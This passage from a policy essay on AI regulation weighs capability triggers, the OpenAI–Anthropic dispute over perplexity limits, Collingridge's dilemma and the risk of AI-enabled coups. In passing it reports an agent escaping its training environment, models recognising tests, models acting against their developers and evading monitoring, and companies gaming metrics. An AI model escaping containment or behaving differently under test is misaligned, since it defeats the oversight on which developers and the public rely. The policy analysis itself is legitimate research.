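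Unlike the Strasbourg test, this imminence test includes numbers, but they describe the size of the harm and still leave it unclear what has to be imminent. A model that could help to design a weapon might be days from release while the first attack was still years away. The government could act before the release only if "imminent" refers to the last opportunity to prevent the attack, as the Strasbourg judges in effect understood the word, rather than to the attack itself.

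The list of causes matters even more for a seizure of power. Suppose a defence minister used a model to direct a loyal police force. The model would be doing what its developer and user wanted, and no cyberattack or biological weapon would be involved, so the government would have no ground for blocking the model even if it wanted to.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A closed list of grounds does restrict whoever applies it, which is a drawback if the main danger comes from AI companies but partly an advantage if the danger comes from a government that wants to switch off models for its own reasons.

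The most tolerant rules apply only after an event. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and the SAFE AI draft would make them liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties. Incident reporting can cover near misses, unlike the criminal law that Kelsen's followers would rely on against extremists. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that an agent escaped from its training environment. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 in response to that escape, without needing a forecast that such escapes were possible.

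Rules of this kind work best for harms that happen often on a small scale before they happen on a large one, such as escapes and break-ins. A hidden loyalty, by contrast, might cause no incident until someone used it, and liability does not deter a person who expects to control the courts after using it.

### The dispute over perplexity

A trigger based on capability needs a way to measure it. In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all leading developers would share, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). A week later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer could pass each limit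 only after showing it had enough safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

As a yardstick they suggested perplexity. A language model reads a text and estimates at each step how likely every possible next word is. If it gave the words that really came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

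A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25 per cent has a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random from four words. At 50 per cent the perplexity is 2, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

OpenAI published the loss scores of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Perplexity is now falling by roughly 14 per cent a year instead of 2. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text from its own code, which other companies do not have. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact.

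On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's own curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss captures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

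The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

Mowshowitz, reading the same data, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. If he is right, an agreement among developers in 2023 never to go much below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

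Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would quickly catch that trick, but they would find it harder to tell whether a new training method that raises perplexity is meant to do so.

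The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He points to evidence, some of it from Anthropic's own models, that faulty training environments contributed to recent incidents.

Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including the neglect of later training. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep finding better training methods that they were not allowed to use. If someone leaked those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would help, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because a flawed standard can be improved and even a temporary delay provides more time. Their conclusion seems right as long as nobody treats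 a good score as proof of safety.

### One number and the Refah poll

The argument resembles the one over the opinion poll that forecast a large majority for Refah. The poll was a poor measure of the party's support, which clearly mattered. Perplexity measures something only loosely connected with danger, though it does so far more exactly. An election could have tested the poll's forecast, but no comparable event will ever show whether a given perplexity score was dangerous.

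Another difference is that Refah did not supply the poll the judges relied on, whereas AI developers calculate their own perplexity and would have a reason to make it look worse. Outside checks might soon become easier, since Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

The Strasbourg judges also had election results as evidence, and Kaplan recommends a similar mix of evidence for AI. Besides loss, he would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would also track how much of the work of building models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Several measures are harder to game than one, but someone still has to decide what to do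 when they conflict. The German court listed factors without weighting them, which can leave much of that decision open.

None of these measures would show who controls a model. Two governments could use the same system, with the same scores, even if courts and parliament supervise its use in one country and one person directs it in the other.

### The evidence dilemma

Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" in the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks and which safeguards work arrives slowly. Governments may commit themselves to ineffective measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait.

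A parliament that regulates AI too early may be right about the danger and still choose the wrong measure, such as a compute threshold that better training methods soon make obsolete. This problem hardly arises with party bans, because a court that bans a party too early has usually chosen an effective measure that was not needed.

Waiting may also not improve the evidence much. The same experts warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good test result may be weaker evidence about a newer model than about an older one. In the error-cost model, waiting lost most of its advantage once the later court made even moderate mistakes.

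The British scholar David Collingridge described an older version of the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harmful effects. By the time they see those effects, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available in case the chosen technology disappoints. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A police force that followed his advice when introducing AI would keep enough trained officers to work without it and would avoid depending on a single supplier. This would cost money every year, and finance ministers would be tempted to cut the spending.

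His advice suits AI in government better than it suits hostile parties. A party grows because voters choose it, and the state can do little to stop that without restricting the party. But the state decides how much of its work to hand over to AI, so it can slow down without restricting anyone's rights. The advice is less useful for mistakes that nobody can correct. A company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a leader who has taken power with the help of AI will not agree to a review.

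### Resilience instead of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than try to stop dangerous capabilities in advance. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend measures that are useful whichever forecast is right, such as stronger cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers and more openness about how companies use AI. They also object that restricting powerful models to a few approved developers would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers' security.

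That objection is especially serious for AI-enabled coups, where exclusive access to the best systems is part of the threat. A trigger that keeps a model from the public may reduce the risk of a biological attack but increase the risk that a few insiders misuse the model. A regulator who considered only the first risk would judge the restriction a success.

Resilience also has a timing problem, however. Cities cannot replace vulnerable software or train new staff in the few months between one model and the next, and some defences are worth building only if someone has foreseen the attack. Delaying new models can give defenders time, so delay and resilience are less opposed than the debate makes them seem. Resilience against a seizure of power also has to exist beforehand, because the new rulers would be in charge of repairing the damage.

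### Who could abuse the triggers

Leading companies know the technology best, and they will try to influence where the thresholds are set. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reads as if the company's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns. Under that draft, developers could pay the evaluators who decide whether their models are dangerous, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Auditors of ordinary companies work under a similar arrangement, but they still want the client to hire them again.

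The choice of capability measure can favour one company over another. A limit on perplexity would do more harm to a developer whose next advance depends on pretraining than to one that relies on reinforcement learning, and outsiders can hardly tell which method a company's next advance depends on. OpenAI and Anthropic may both be sincere in their technical arguments, but the choice would affect each company's business. Competition authorities also normally forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their best products, for good reasons.

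Smaller companies would find audits and licences harder to afford. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by putting the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That protects newcomers, but a small company that suddenly built a dangerous model might face too few checks.

Governments could do more damage with such triggers than companies could. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. An administration could delay approval for a company that refused to work for the police, or grant it quickly to one that agreed. It could do this without banning any company, and could always cite safety as the reason.

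A second authority can protect people if federal officials ignore a danger or favour a particular company. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have given the federal government power over unsafe models while overriding state AI laws. The three later proposals leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could still protect its residents if federal officials failed to.

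The German procedure for party bans offers another safeguard, because the politicians who apply for a ban do not decide on it. An AI law could similarly have independent evaluators measure a model's abilities and a court promptly review any order to stop it, with the reasons published as far as security allows. Current practice is far from this. In June 2026, an unpublished directive led Anthropic to switch off two models. But even a careful procedure for releasing models would not limit what a government does with a model afterwards, and the EU's national security exemption covers many of the systems that a leader would need for a coup.
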